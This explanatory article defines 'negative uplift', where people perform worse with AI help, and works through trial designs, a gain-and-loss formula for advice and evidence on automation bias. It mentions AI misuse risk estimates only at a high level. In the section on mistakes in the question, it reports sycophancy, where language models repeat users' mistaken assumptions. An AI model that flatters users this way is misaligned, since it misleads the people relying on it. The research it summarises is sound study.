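# Negative uplift: when AI assistance makes people perform worse, and whether AI errors hold back misuse

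## What negative uplift means

Uplift is the difference between how well people do a task with help from artificial intelligence (AI) and how well comparable people do it without. Uplift is negative when the people with AI do worse. Researchers usually measure it in randomised trials, assigning people by chance to work with the AI or to join a control group that works without it. The AI is now mostly a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which writes fluent answers that are sometimes wrong. Such help raises performance on average, but it lowers performance on some tasks and for some people.

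Negative uplift matters for misuse because a risk assessment has to estimate how much AI helps a person who intends harm. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated that if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. If mistakes in the AI's advice made the 10-point increase smaller, the estimated risk would be lower too, and if the advice left would-be attackers less able than before, the risk would fall below 0.15%.

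In an invented example, 200 people get the same difficult tax question. Half are allowed to search the internet, and 60 of those 100 find the right answer. The other 100 are also allowed to ask an AI. If 70 of them get it right, uplift is +10 percentage points. If 60 do, uplift is zero. If only 50 do, uplift is −10 points, and the AI has made the group perform worse overall.

A model's errors can reduce uplift without making it negative. Suppose 60 of 100 people would reach the right answer without AI, 90 would with error-free advice, and 70 did with the advice the AI actually gave. The errors lowered the number by 20, but the AI still helped 10 more people reach the right answer than would have without it. This is reduced uplift. It is measured against error-free advice, while negative uplift is measured against having no AI. An ordinary trial has no group that receives error-free advice.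 Evidence that a model misled some participants therefore suggests reduced uplift at most, unless a comparison with the control group shows that people did worse with the AI overall.

"Negative uplift" is an awkward phrase, like "negative growth", because "uplift" implies improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because that implication can bias how researchers design and report their trials, and prefers the neutral statistical term "treatment effect". Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call "uplift" "a misnomer" because some uplift studies find no increase. The word survives because policy debate has settled on it, but organisations use it differently. RAND, a research institute, has applied it to any rise in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute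 has tied it to bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model.

### The choice of comparison

In the tax example the control group could search the internet. Other control groups would have given other answers. Take the case where 70 of the hundred people with AI succeed, and set different groups beside them:

| Comparison | Right answers out of 100 | People with AI | Difference |
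|---|---|---|---|
| People with no help | 45 | 70 | +25 |
| People with internet search | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| People with a human adviser | 80 | 70 | −10 |
| The AI working alone | 85 | 70 | −15 |

Nothing about the AI or its users changes from row to row, and yet the sign flips. (The last row is not uplift in the strict sense, since it has no unaided people in it.)

Real trials differ in this way. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running such studies, and heard of control groups that had basic internet search, non-AI software or access to human experts. One interviewee pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI coding assistant. A trial of Copilot therefore measures what it adds to autocomplete, or to whatever else the control group has. The right comparison depends on what the person would otherwise have used. A firm that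 could seat a senior colleague next to a trainee should compare the AI with the colleague. For misuse, the usual comparison is with public information, which an attacker could consult anyway. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study led from Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) define uplift as the gain in a non-expert's ability over public tools alone, and they gave their control group a search engine.

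It is also getting harder to keep AI out of the control group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, warns that search engines increasingly have AI built in and that control participants may use a commercial chatbot after hours. Both problems make the two groups more alike and pull the measured difference towards zero, so a trial can miss harm as well as benefit. The difference also shrinks when people who are given the AI don't use it. Trials often report the effect of being offered AI, which includes people who never used it and can differ a good deal from the effect on those who did.

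*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests checking any claimed result by restating it in a sentence that names the population and task, the AI access, the size of the change, the outcome, the comparison and the period. A claim that can't be restated this way probably goes further than its evidence.

### Better than the person, worse than the AI

The last row of the table is often confused with negative uplift. People with AI can do worse than the AI alone, which is disappointing, but the uplift is not negative if they still do better than people without AI.

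The best-known statement of it is in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a correction for small samples. People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 74% of the unassisted ones. But people working with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

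Vaccaro and colleagues call the first comparison "human augmentation" and the second "human-AI synergy". Augmentation is the same as uplift, and it was positive. The −0.23 means that, on the measures the experimenters chose, combining the person and the AI worked worse on average than giving the task to whichever performed better alone.

Two of their worked cases, both from the same experimental design, show how this happens. In the task of spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Uplift was +14 points, but the pair still scored 4 points below the AI alone. A person who accepted every suggestion would have scored 73%. People scored lower, so they must have overruled the AI when it was right more often than they corrected it when it was wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define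 under-reliance as rejecting correct advice and overreliance as accepting incorrect advice. A pair can score below the AI only if people under-rely on it. Negative uplift occurs when people give up their own right answers for wrong advice more often than they replace their own wrong answers with correct advice. A simple formula can express this balance.

In the other task, classifying images of birds, people alone scored 81% and the AI 73%. Accepting every suggestion would have meant negative uplift of 8 points, but people working with the AI scored 90%. So an AI that is worse than its user can still help if the user can tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it. The pattern held across their data: pairs showed positive uplift over the person alone when the person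 was stronger than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

Most of those experiments predate today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the data. Their release of October 26, 2026 covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Both results were similar to the earlier ones. People with AI outperformed people alone by g = 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding the experiments that fitted worst changed these estimates to 0.45 and −0.20. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, so 0.53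 may be somewhat too high.

In the newer data, human-AI pairs beat unaided people by a wide margin on tasks where the AI alone outperformed the person, but not on tasks where the person outperformed the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because the experiments also differ in many other ways. Still, it suggests looking for negative uplift in tasks that people do better than the model.

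### What an average can hide

A pooled g of 0.53 can still include many cases in which AI assistance made people perform worse. In the 2026 analysis, real differences between studies, rather than chance, accounted for roughly 93% of the variation in uplift. Uplift was much higher than average for some tasks and users and lower for others, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this spread limits what the average implies for any particular use.

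The same thing can happen within a single trial. Suppose uplift on the tax question is zero, with 60 right answers in each group. The AI may have changed nobody's answer, or it may have corrected 15 people and misled another 15. The totals would be the same in both cases. The researchers can't identify the 15 who were misled, because they see each person answer the question either with the AI or without it, never both. They can sort participants beforehand by skill, training or experience with AI, then compare similar people with and without the AI, but few trials have enough participants to do this well.

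Marketing statisticians ran into this problem earlier and were using the word "uplift" in the 2000s. *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees*, from the consultancy Stochastic Solutions, describes the method as modelling the change in behaviour that results directly from a treatment such as a marketing campaign. In the standard case, a phone company contacts customers to stop them from leaving. Stochastic Solutions divides those customers into "immovables", who do the same thing whether or not the company contacts them, "persuadables", who stay because of the contact, and "sleeping dogs", who would have stayed but leave because of it. *Identifying who can be saved and who will be driven away*, also from Stochastic Solutions, explains that unhappy customers often stay only out of lethargy, which the contact ends. The company's net result is the number of persuadables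 saved minus the number of sleeping dogs lost. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school publication, a researcher described campaigns that seemed to do nothing on average but clearly worked for customers with certain easily observed traits.

In marketing, "sleeping dogs" are customers with negative uplift. The marketing method and the AI trials are separate lines of work, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats the two senses of "uplift" as unrelated. But in both, a group's uplift is its gains minus its losses.

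Differences between users matter a great deal when assessing misuse, because the average trial participant may not resemble any actual attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately by user group and level of expertise. A state laboratory may gain little relative to its high starting level, but even a small gain could matter more there because the laboratory already has specialists and equipment.

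### Three ways to be worse off

In the examples so far, AI assistance led people to wrong answers, but it can also make them take longer to reach the right ones. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, ran a trial in early 2025 in which experienced open-source software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools (interval 2% to 39%). That figure now looks out of date. METR (2026) reported on a follow-up in which ten of the original developers worked an estimated 18% faster with AI and 47 new ones an estimated 4% faster, though both intervals include zero. METR distrusts these estimates because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed work on which AI saves the most time. METR thinks the tools probably now speed up such developers.

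Speed can improve while accuracy falls, or the reverse, and a combined score obscures the difference. *AutoAnalysis* puts completion times and accuracy on a single scale, reversing the sign where lower is better, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that gains in speed and accuracy are not equivalent for practical decisions. The measured effect can also depend on how finely a trial scores its participants. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial with 153 novices, measuring progress through the steps revealed effects that did not show up in a count of successes.

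The remaining kind of loss appears only when people later work without the AI. A student might get every homework problem right with a chatbot, which counts as positive uplift, and then do badly in an exam without one. A trial that ends with the homework would miss this loss, so researchers have to bring both groups back and test everyone without AI. Most of the pooled evidence does not show whether such losses occur. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates do not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

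## When advice costs more than it gives

The balance between the answers that advice corrects and the answers that it spoils depends on four quantities:

- a is the share of the AI's advice that is right.
- h is the user's chance of being right without the AI.
- p is the chance that a user who would have been wrong takes right advice.
- q is the chance that a user who would have been right takes wrong advice.

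Assume to begin with that h is the same whether the AI happens to be right or wrong. The AI is then right and the user wrong on a share a(1 − h) of questions, and in a fraction p of those cases the user switches to the right answer. The AI is wrong and the user right on a share (1 − a)h, and in a fraction q of those cases the user gives up a right answer. So

uplift = a(1 − h)p − (1 − a)hq

On all other questions, the user and the AI are either both right or both wrong, and the formula assumes that advice makes no difference in these cases.

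Suppose a user would get 60 of 100 questions right alone and the AI gets 70 right. On 28 questions the AI is right and the user is wrong, and on 18 the reverse is true. If the user follows half of the right advice and a third of the wrong advice on these questions, 14 answers improve and 6 get worse, for an uplift of +8 points.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent equation, in which p is the "hit rate" and q the "false alarm rate". The paper pools 10 datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People who were wrong switched to the AI's right answer 34% of the time (p = 0.34), and people who were right gave up their answer after wrong advice 20% of the time (q = 0.20). The AI was right when the user was wrong in 21% of all cases, and wrong when the user was right in 13%. Multiplying these shares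 by p and q gives a gain of about 7 percentage points and a loss of about 2.6, for an uplift of roughly 4.5 points. The paper's direct comparison of people with and without advice implies a slightly smaller uplift, about 3 points.

### Break-even accuracy

Gains and losses cancel out when

a/(1 − a) = hq / ((1 − h)p)

The left side is the odds that the advice is right. The right side is the user's own odds of being right, h/(1 − h), multiplied by q/p, the ratio of how readily the user takes wrong advice to how readily they take right advice. The value of a that solves the equation is the break-even accuracy for that user and task, and an AI less accurate than that does net harm.

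Here are three invented users, with their uplift at three levels of AI accuracy:

| User | h | p | q | Break-even accuracy | Uplift at a = 0.2 | Uplift at a = 0.5 | Uplift at a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5% | +0.12 | +0.36 | +0.60 |
| Intermediate | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 42% | −0.13 | +0.05 | +0.23 |
| Expert | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 64% | −0.06 | −0.02 | +0.02 |

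The novice accepts 80% of all advice, right or wrong, and still gains from an AI that is wrong 80% of the time. Alone, the novice would get 5 of 100 questions right. Wrong advice makes them miss about 3 of those, while right advice adds about 15 correct answers. The intermediate user is more careful but would get 50 right alone, so they have more to lose, and they lose the most from a bad AI. The expert has even more to lose but loses less because they reject 90% of the wrong advice.

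Uplift can never fall below −h, so wrong advice can lower this novice's chance of success by at most 5 points, however gullible they are. Uplift can still be negative. If the AI were right only 2% of the time, the novice's uplift would be about −2 points. The same limit applies to a would-be attacker with almost no chance of success alone. AI errors can make the attacker's uplift smaller, but they can hardly push the chance of success much below where it started. The numbers in the table are only illustrations, and evidence on real novices and experts comes later.

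For a given h, the break-even point depends on the ratio q/p, which reflects how well the user tells right advice from wrong. General trustfulness doesn't affect it. If a user becomes twice as likely to take any advice, p and q both double, and so does the uplift, whether positive or negative. If a user can't tell right advice from wrong, p equals q and the uplift is p(a − h), so the AI helps if it is more accurate than the user and harms if it is less accurate.

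How often people accept advice doesn't show whether it helps them. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the example of an AI that is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no decisions and a person who follows it on 7 of the 10. The person could get anywhere from 4 to 10 decisions right, depending on which recommendations they follow. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise distinguishes between losses caused by following an AI too much or too little and losses caused by failing to tell good advice from bad.

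### When people and AI fail on the same questions

The formula so far treats the user's mistakes and the AI's as unrelated, which is rarely true, since some questions are hard for both. Let c be the extra share of questions that both get right, beyond the share ah expected by chance. Both kinds of disagreement then become rarer by c, and

uplift = a(1 − h)p − (1 − a)hq − c(p − q)

Each bit of overlap removes one chance to gain p and one chance to lose q. Overlap therefore lowers uplift for a user who takes right advice more readily than wrong advice, but changes nothing for a user who can't tell the difference.

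The overlap between human and AI mistakes can be large. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared an AI model, Sonnet, with the plurality answer of three human raters. The raters' answer was right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet's on 65.3%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the raters would have been right and Sonnet wrong on about 22% of items, but this happened on 12.7%. Sonnet would have been right and the raters wrong on about 24%, but this happened on 15.5%. If these raters had the intermediate user's p and q, the overlap would cut their uplift from about 6.3 points to 4.5.

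AI advice can also make people less accurate when the AI relies on the same evidence they do. Someone who has read a misleading article may take it as confirmation when a chatbot that drew on the same article repeats its claim. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who adds the AI's evidence to her own as if the two were independent, and so counts the shared part twice. If the AI is weak, the little it adds doesn't make up for the double counting, and she ends up less accurate than she was alone.

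In their model, a weak AI can harm a worker only if she already has a large share of its evidence. The condition is λ > 1 − β/2, where λ is the share she already has and β is the weight she gives the AI, with 1 meaning full weight. Suppose a worker is right 76% of the time alone, gives the AI full weight and already has 90% of its evidence. The equations imply that any AI that is right less than about 74% of the time lowers her accuracy, but by no more than about one percentage point. Giving the AI even more weight would make the loss bigger.

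Kong and colleagues then fitted the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning before and after seeing an AI's response. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. The workers gave the AI only about 29% of the ideal weight, so its advice would have made them less accurate only if the overlap exceeded 86%. Double counting can make people perform worse with AI, but the estimated overlap here was far below that threshold, at 7% for one AI model and 13% for the other.

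### Measuring p and q

To measure p and q, researchers need to know what each person would have answered without the advice. They usually collect an answer, show the advice and let the person revise. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines two measures for this design. "Relative AI reliance" (p) is how often people whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice. "Relative self-reliance" (1 − q) is how often people whose first answer was correct kept it after getting wrong advice.

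Their experiment is a good test of the formula. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and the researchers chose reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. In the group that saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%, so p was 0.30 and q was 0.28. These participants could barely tell right advice from wrong. They were right 55.5% of the time before advice, which puts their break-even accuracy at about 54%, just above the AI's 50%. The formula predicts a loss of 1.2 percentage points. Their accuracy fell 1.6 points, to 53.9%, though that drop was too small to rule out chance.

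The same AI was right on 86% of reviews before the researchers chose which ones to show. If people had taken its advice at the same rates with that accuracy, the uplift would have been about +9 points. The same rates of taking advice can therefore produce a slight loss or a solid gain, depending on which cases the experimenter selects, so a result of "no benefit" or "harm" should be reported with the AI's accuracy in that experiment.

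In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed data from five earlier studies to measure how much of their performance people keep when the advice is wrong. In one study, 244 non-experts made 24 judgements about art and received misleading advice on five of them. On those five, their accuracy fell from 0.512 before the advice to 0.340 after it. In another, 223 professionals with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology made 24 judgements in that field, also with misleading advice on five. Their accuracy on those five fell from 0.510 to 0.439.

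When all the advice is wrong, a is zero and the formula reduces to −hq. In the art study, relative self-reliance was 0.666, so the formula predicts a loss of 0.171, and the actual loss was 0.172. In the dermatology study, relative self-reliance was 0.851, so the formula predicts a loss of 0.076, and the actual loss was 0.071.

These figures cover only the five judgements in each study on which the advice was wrong, not the 19 on which it was right. They also compare people with their own first answers rather than with a control group, so they don't show negative uplift for the whole task. Relative AI reliance was 0.306 in art and 0.100 in dermatology. If people working alone would have done about as well on the other 19 judgements as on the five, the formula gives an overall uplift of roughly +8 points in art and +2 in dermatology. The professionals resisted bad advice much better, but they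 also took very little of the good advice.

The size of the loss varied a lot in Liu's other data. In a trip-planning study, misleading advice lowered accuracy only from 0.473 to 0.457. In a chess study, the quality of the AI's advice dropped without warning from 80% to 20%. Among players who had been getting the better advice, the share of good moves fell from 70% to 21% over the next five trials, then recovered to 33% in the five after that. This shows that p and q can lag behind a change in a, since people kept following the advice for a while after it got worse. It doesn't show that they would have played better without AI, because the 70% baseline comes from their play with a good AI.

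In the art study, participants who were least harmed by misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was right (a correlation of −0.42). Many who seemed resilient may therefore just have been reluctant to take any advice.

Relative reliance is a common measure but not a standard one. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 measured relative AI reliance and 20 used laypeople or crowd workers as participants. Most of the tasks had fixed answers that a user could accept or reject, and there are still few measures for open-ended chatbot output.

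Evidence from conversations also casts doubt on the formula's assumption that nothing changes when both the person and the AI are wrong. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed an experiment in which 1,621 people received one-way advice with explanations. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the AI did worse than people without it, as the formula would predict. But their main data were conversations from ChatBench, the same experiment that Kong and colleagues used, and in those conversations people improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. The AI may supply a useful definition or a partly correct method, which the person then uses to work out the answer.

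The weaker of the two models in that experiment, Llama-3.1-8B, was right on 39% of questions by itself, while people alone were right on 55.5%. People who worked with it still gained about 16 points. However, the advice they received may have been much more accurate than 39%, because Kong and colleagues kept only the cases in which the AI settled on a definite answer, and the model was right in 79% of those.

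### Work with many steps

A long job, such as migrating a company's accounts to new software, succeeds only if every essential step does. Suppose it has 20 such steps, and the advice for each has an independent 5% chance of containing an error that nobody detects. The chance that all 20 steps go right would be 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the job would be more likely to fail than to succeed.

Whether that is negative uplift depends on how the person would have done without the advice. Someone who gets each step right 80% of the time alone has about a 1% chance of finishing, and an AI that brings them to 95% per step raises that chance to 36%. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time has an 82% chance alone. If relying on the AI lowers them to 95% per step, their chance falls 46 points, to 36%. Small gains or losses at each step become large ones over the whole chain, and skilled people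 have more to lose.

Retries make success more likely if the person can tell that the job has failed and has the means to start again. With a 36% chance per attempt and independent errors, the chance of at least one success is 59% after two attempts, 74% after three and 89% after five. The skilled worker's loss shrinks from 46 points with one attempt to about 11 with five. But if the AI gives the same wrong instruction every time and the user never questions it, every attempt will fail for the same reason.

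Feedback during the work can help even more than starting over, because it lets people fix an error before later steps build on it. If people notice and fix half of the errors they would otherwise have missed, the error rate per step falls to 2.5% and the chance of finishing rises to 60%. If they fix four fifths, the chance of finishing rises to 82%. Software often gives such feedback, since a crash shows where the program went wrong, while someone preparing a tax return gets almost none until an inspector reads it.

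The 36% figure also holds only if errors at each step are independent. If errors cluster, more attempts finish without one. For example, if one misunderstanding always spoiled ten steps at once, the same average error rate of 5% per step would give a success rate of about 90%. Multiplying success rates across steps therefore gives only a rough estimate of how often a real project would succeed.

### Costs outside the formula

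The formula measures how many answers are right, but not how long they take. Suppose a task takes 10 minutes by hand, and checking the AI's attempt takes 3. If the attempt is right, the user finishes in 3 minutes. If it is wrong, the user spots the mistake and does the task by hand, for a total of 13 minutes. The AI saves time on average only if it is right more than 30% of the time, which is the checking time divided by the working time. If it is right 20% of the time, the average task takes 11 minutes instead of 10. This user never accepts a wrong answer, so q is zero and accuracy doesn't suffer, but the work takes longer. Under a deadline, the delay can leave some of it unfinished.

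A chatbot can also make people do worse by replacing a better source of help. In the tax example of the previous section, 45 of 100 people found the right answer with no help and 60 did with internet search. Suppose that people who have a chatbot don't bother to search. If half its advice is right, and they follow half of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, 52 will end up with the right answer. That is 7 more than with no help, but 8 fewer than with the search they would otherwise have done.

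Experiments in which people answer before seeing any advice will tend to miss this loss, because everyone has already done their own work. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions involve no such independent first judgement, and that giving one may anchor people to it. Someone who asks the chatbot first has no answer of their own to stick to. The values of p and q from these experiments may therefore be too low for everyday use, and they don't include the harm from unused sources.

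The formula also treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer, but a person who knows they are stuck can ask for help or leave the job alone. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) includes an experiment with 876 people, some of whom automatically saw AI advice. Advice made people about 33 percentage points less likely to withhold judgement, and their accuracy fell by about 20 points, or 13 when the answers carried stakes. The experiment is a poor guide to how often ordinary chatbot use backfires, because a 20-point fall is possible only if at least a fifth of the advice was wrong. It does show that seeing an AI's answer can make people less likely to withhold judgement even when doing so would protect them from a mistake.

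## Why people act on wrong advice

A gardener has been overwatering his tomato plants. Their leaves turn yellow, and he assumes they need more water. He asks a chatbot how much more to give them, and it gives him a watering schedule. He could catch the mistake when he words the question, reads the answer, decides whether to check it, picks up the watering can, looks at the plants a week later, or works out what went wrong.

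The uplift formula uses a single number, q, for the chance that someone who would have been right takes wrong advice. Looking at each stage the advice goes through helps explain why q is high for some tasks and low for others.

### Mistakes in the question

The gardener's question assumed that the plants needed water. Language models often accept such assumptions. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user even when the user is wrong.

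In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied how sycophancy affects advice in real conversations. They gave 60 people with little chatbot experience four imaginary survival scenarios, each with a set of items to rank. People ranked the items alone, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and then submitted a final version. The researchers scored people's rankings, and GPT-4o's own top six, against an expert ranking.

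People's first rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that did not belong in the experts' list. People who made more of these mistakes got recommendations from the assistant that contained more mistakes. When the advice repeated all of a person's mistakes, it scored about 0.39 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when it repeated none, and the person's final ranking scored about 0.09 lower.

These are correlations, and people who know less about survival may both supply more mistakes and be worse at rejecting bad advice. Nobody in the experiment worked without AI, so it can't show negative uplift. When an AI repeats a mistake the user already holds, it misses a chance to correct it, which by itself reduces uplift without making it negative. The repetition causes a net loss only if the user would otherwise have found the mistake, as the gardener might have done by asking a neighbour.

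Koyuturk and colleagues also point out that a model may repeat a user's mistakes even if it has no tendency to please the user, because words already in a conversation are more likely to appear in the model's reply.

### Why wrong answers look right

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. The same process produces right and wrong answers, so both tend to have good grammar, a firm tone and plenty of detail. In a human adviser, these qualities are some evidence of knowledge. A neighbour who has never grown tomatoes will probably hesitate or stay vague, while a chatbot's watering schedule looks equally precise whether it is right or wrong.

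A model's stated confidence is not always a useful guide to whether its answer is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer each question 20 times and rate its confidence each time. They tested whether its combined confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. It did so fairly well on a mixed set of 191 hard questions, where a randomly picked right answer had higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one about 80% of the time. On 306 transcripts in which the model had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance.

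Someone who asks a chatbot a question once normally sees no such rating. To find out whether the answer is wrong, they have to check it against something else.

### The decision to check

Automation bias is the tendency to rely blindly on AI recommendations. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) consider it most damaging when people accept wrong advice on tasks they would have done correctly alone, which is the case q measures.

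Skipping a check can be reasonable. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes, always reveals an error if there is one, and then saves an hour of wasted work. If the advice is wrong 20% of the time, checking saves 12 minutes on average, which is more than the 5 minutes it takes. If the advice is wrong 5% of the time, checking saves only 3 minutes and isn't worth doing. People therefore have good reason to check less as AI becomes more reliable, but each remaining error is then more likely to go unnoticed. Skipping checks becomes a mistake when people misjudge how often the AI fails, or apply a habit learned on easy tasks to a task where it fails often.

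*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. It distinguishes this from using a calculator, where a person hands over one defined part of a task and keeps control of the rest. Its three experiments, with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an intuitive but wrong answer. Some participants worked alone. Others could consult a chatbot whenever they liked, and hidden instructions made it answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

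People chose to consult the chatbot on more than half of the trials. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after it had made errors. The pattern persisted when the second experiment added time pressure and when the third added payment for right answers and feedback after each question. People who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) were more likely to accept the chatbot's answers uncritically.

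The 15-point loss is negative uplift on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Uplift on the whole test depends on how many it got wrong. If the gains and losses per question stayed the same, they would cancel out with a chatbot that was right 37.5% of the time (15 divided by 40). Any chatbot more accurate than that would have raised people's overall scores, even with people following its wrong answers.

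*Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026), a news article about the experiments, reports that people accepted wrong answers 80% of the time. The harm can be far smaller than that rate, since some of those people would have been wrong anyway.

### Overreliance without negative uplift

In the study by Xu and colleagues, people followed the AI on most of the questions it got wrong and still did no worse than people without its suggestions. The researchers selected questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, drawn from subjects including general knowledge, reading comprehension, advanced science and the detection of deception. One group of online workers answered without suggestions. Another group saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The results cover 122 questions:

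| Questions | Right without suggestions | Right with suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| AI wrong (76) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points |
| All (122) | 28.4% | 38.3% | +9.9 points |

On the questions the AI got wrong, people adopted a suggestion 61% of the time. They were still slightly more accurate on those questions than the other group, but the difference could be due to chance (interval −2.2 to +12.7 points).

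There are two likely reasons. First, people without suggestions got only 19.3% of these questions right, so most of those who adopted a wrong answer would have been wrong anyway. Second, people saw two suggestions, and one could be right even when the researchers counted the AI as wrong, because they judged it by its usual answer. People who adopted a suggestion on these questions were right 22% of the time. A wrong suggestion could also be close enough to the truth for people to correct it.

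The comparison is weaker because both groups could search the internet and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. The first group therefore did not work entirely without AI, and the study measures what the two suggestions added to the help people found for themselves.

In the full set of 191 questions, Xu and colleagues found 15 that most people answered correctly without suggestions but most answered incorrectly after seeing two wrong ones. Some of these questions depended on taste or culture, such as which cartoon caption was funniest. Others were tedious, such as working through a deeply nested logical expression. A careful person could solve the tedious ones alone, but accepting a suggestion let people avoid the work.

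Xu and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to how hard it is to check an answer. A suggested answer about a long story can direct readers to the relevant passage, which they can then read, but checking an answer about a long logical expression means redoing the whole task. Someone who trusts the AI equally in both cases may therefore catch a wrong answer about the story and accept one about the expression.

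### Acting or holding back

People who accept wrong advice can still decide they don't know enough to act on it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* found that they seldom do, even when the advice appears only if they ask for it. Its five experiments, with 3,132 participants in total, used questions about small visual details that online text seldom mentions, such as the colour of a team's uniform in a film. Participants could always decline to answer, and the researchers deliberately used a model that got almost all the questions wrong.

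In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. A later experiment with 812 people also measured accuracy and confidence. People answered 28% of the questions correctly without AI and 10% with it, a negative uplift of 18 points, while their average confidence rose from about 30 to 76.

The researchers then offered some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one and gave nothing for declining to answer. With these incentives, people with AI consulted it on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their share of right answers rose from 10% to 17%. That was still about half the 33% that people without AI achieved under the same incentives. People with AI declined to answer only 2% of the time.

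The size of the loss depends on the model. The researchers tried GPT-5.5 and two other leading models, which often got the same questions right, though all three failed the hardest one.

Outside a quiz, people can also act on part of the advice. If the gardener follows the schedule for only two of his twenty plants, he risks less and can compare them with the rest. This works only when people can divide the task and have time to wait for the result. Someone filing a tax return, for example, can't test the advice on part of it first.

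### Seeing the result and assigning blame

People rely less on a source after seeing its advice fail, but they may not adjust enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt to draw ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, depending on the group. People then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, where each success earned 50 cents.

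Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. At the success rate people had just watched, each attempt would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents respectively. That value fell by 20 cents from the first group to the last, but bids fell by only 6. Bidders had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so doubts about their own skill may have lowered bids in all three groups. Failures on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones.

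Those participants had unusually clear feedback. They saw each diagram beside the sketch it was supposed to match, and then a summary of the error rate. The gardener's feedback is less clear, because he gets his result a week later and yellow leaves have many possible causes.

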